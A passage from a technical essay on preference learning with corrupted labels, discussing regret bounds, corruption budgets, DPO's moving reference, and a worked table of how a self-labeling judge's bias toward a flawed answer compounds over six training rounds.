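The gaps left by assuming linear rewards and a fixed true reward look easier to close than some of the others. Shi and colleagues also prove a version for nonlinear rewards, with general measures of complexity in place of $d$. Their algorithm keeps only a sample of the past comparisons, chosen to give nearly the same estimates as the full history. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) lets an adversary choose new rewards in every round, and the extra regret from corruption is still proportional to $dC$. However, the learner in that setting sees numerical scores instead of comparisons.

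Discarding old comparisons is a more serious departure because the weights rely on uncorrupted labels accumulating until a few bad ones can't outweigh them. If each round starts with a fresh batch, the uncertainty $u_k$ goes back up and the same flipped labels can do as much damage as in the first round. DPO's moving reference retains what the model learned in earlier rounds, but only as changes in its probabilities. It doesn't record how much evidence supported each change, so a later round can't use the old comparisons to correct that change.

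Regret is also an incomplete measure of compounding because it counts lost reward, not how often a flaw appears. Suppose needless formatting lowers an answer's true reward by 0.02. If training spreads it from 20% of answers to all of them, the average loss rises by only 0.016. A bound of 0.05 on average loss would still hold, even if the flaw became more common in every round. The theorems are therefore better at ruling out large losses of quality than the spread of minor flaws, and the clearest experimental cases of compounding involve minor flaws.

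### Corruption that the loop produces itself

The adversary in these theorems can react to everything the learner does, so the guarantees allow for corruption that depends on the model's answers. The budget $\omega$ is difficult to set, however, because Shi and colleagues require it to hold for every sequence of policies the learner might follow. For a frozen reward model, it must therefore account for the error on the worst answers that any policy could find. If the reward model is accurate on the starting model's answers but badly wrong in some unexplored region, the budget is very large and the guarantee is correspondingly weak.

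When a model labels its own answers, the corruption can grow as the model changes. In the earlier example of a self-labeled loop, the judge rewards an answer's log-probability, beta is 1 and the reference moves. The model starts by writing the flawed answer 55% of the time, and as a judge it also prefers that answer with a probability of 55%. Suppose that people would prefer it only 45% of the time. The table adds up the error in the preference probability, counting one comparison of the two answers per round:

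| Round | Judge prefers the flawed answer | Error in this round | Total error | Total if the error had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 59.9% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 69.1% | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 96.1% | 0.51 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.55 | 1.93 | 0.60 |

If a developer had measured the judge's error in the first round and budgeted for the same error in every later round, the budget would have been less than a third of the total error over six rounds. The error can't exceed 0.55 per comparison, so a budget of $0.55K$ would always be large enough. The guarantee would then hold, but it would rule out almost nothing, because a budget that size covers even a judge that prefers the flawed answer every time.

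A fixed reference could provide a more useful limit on corruption. In the case worked out earlier, with a beta of 2, the flawed answer never exceeds 60% of the model's output under a fixed reference. The judge's error stays below 0.15 in every round, so a developer could set a budget of $0.15K$ before training. Under the moving reference with the same beta, the error still climbs toward 0.55. The budget theorems described here assume a corruption budget and include no KL penalty, so using the fixed-reference limit would require a theorem that derives the budget from that penalty.
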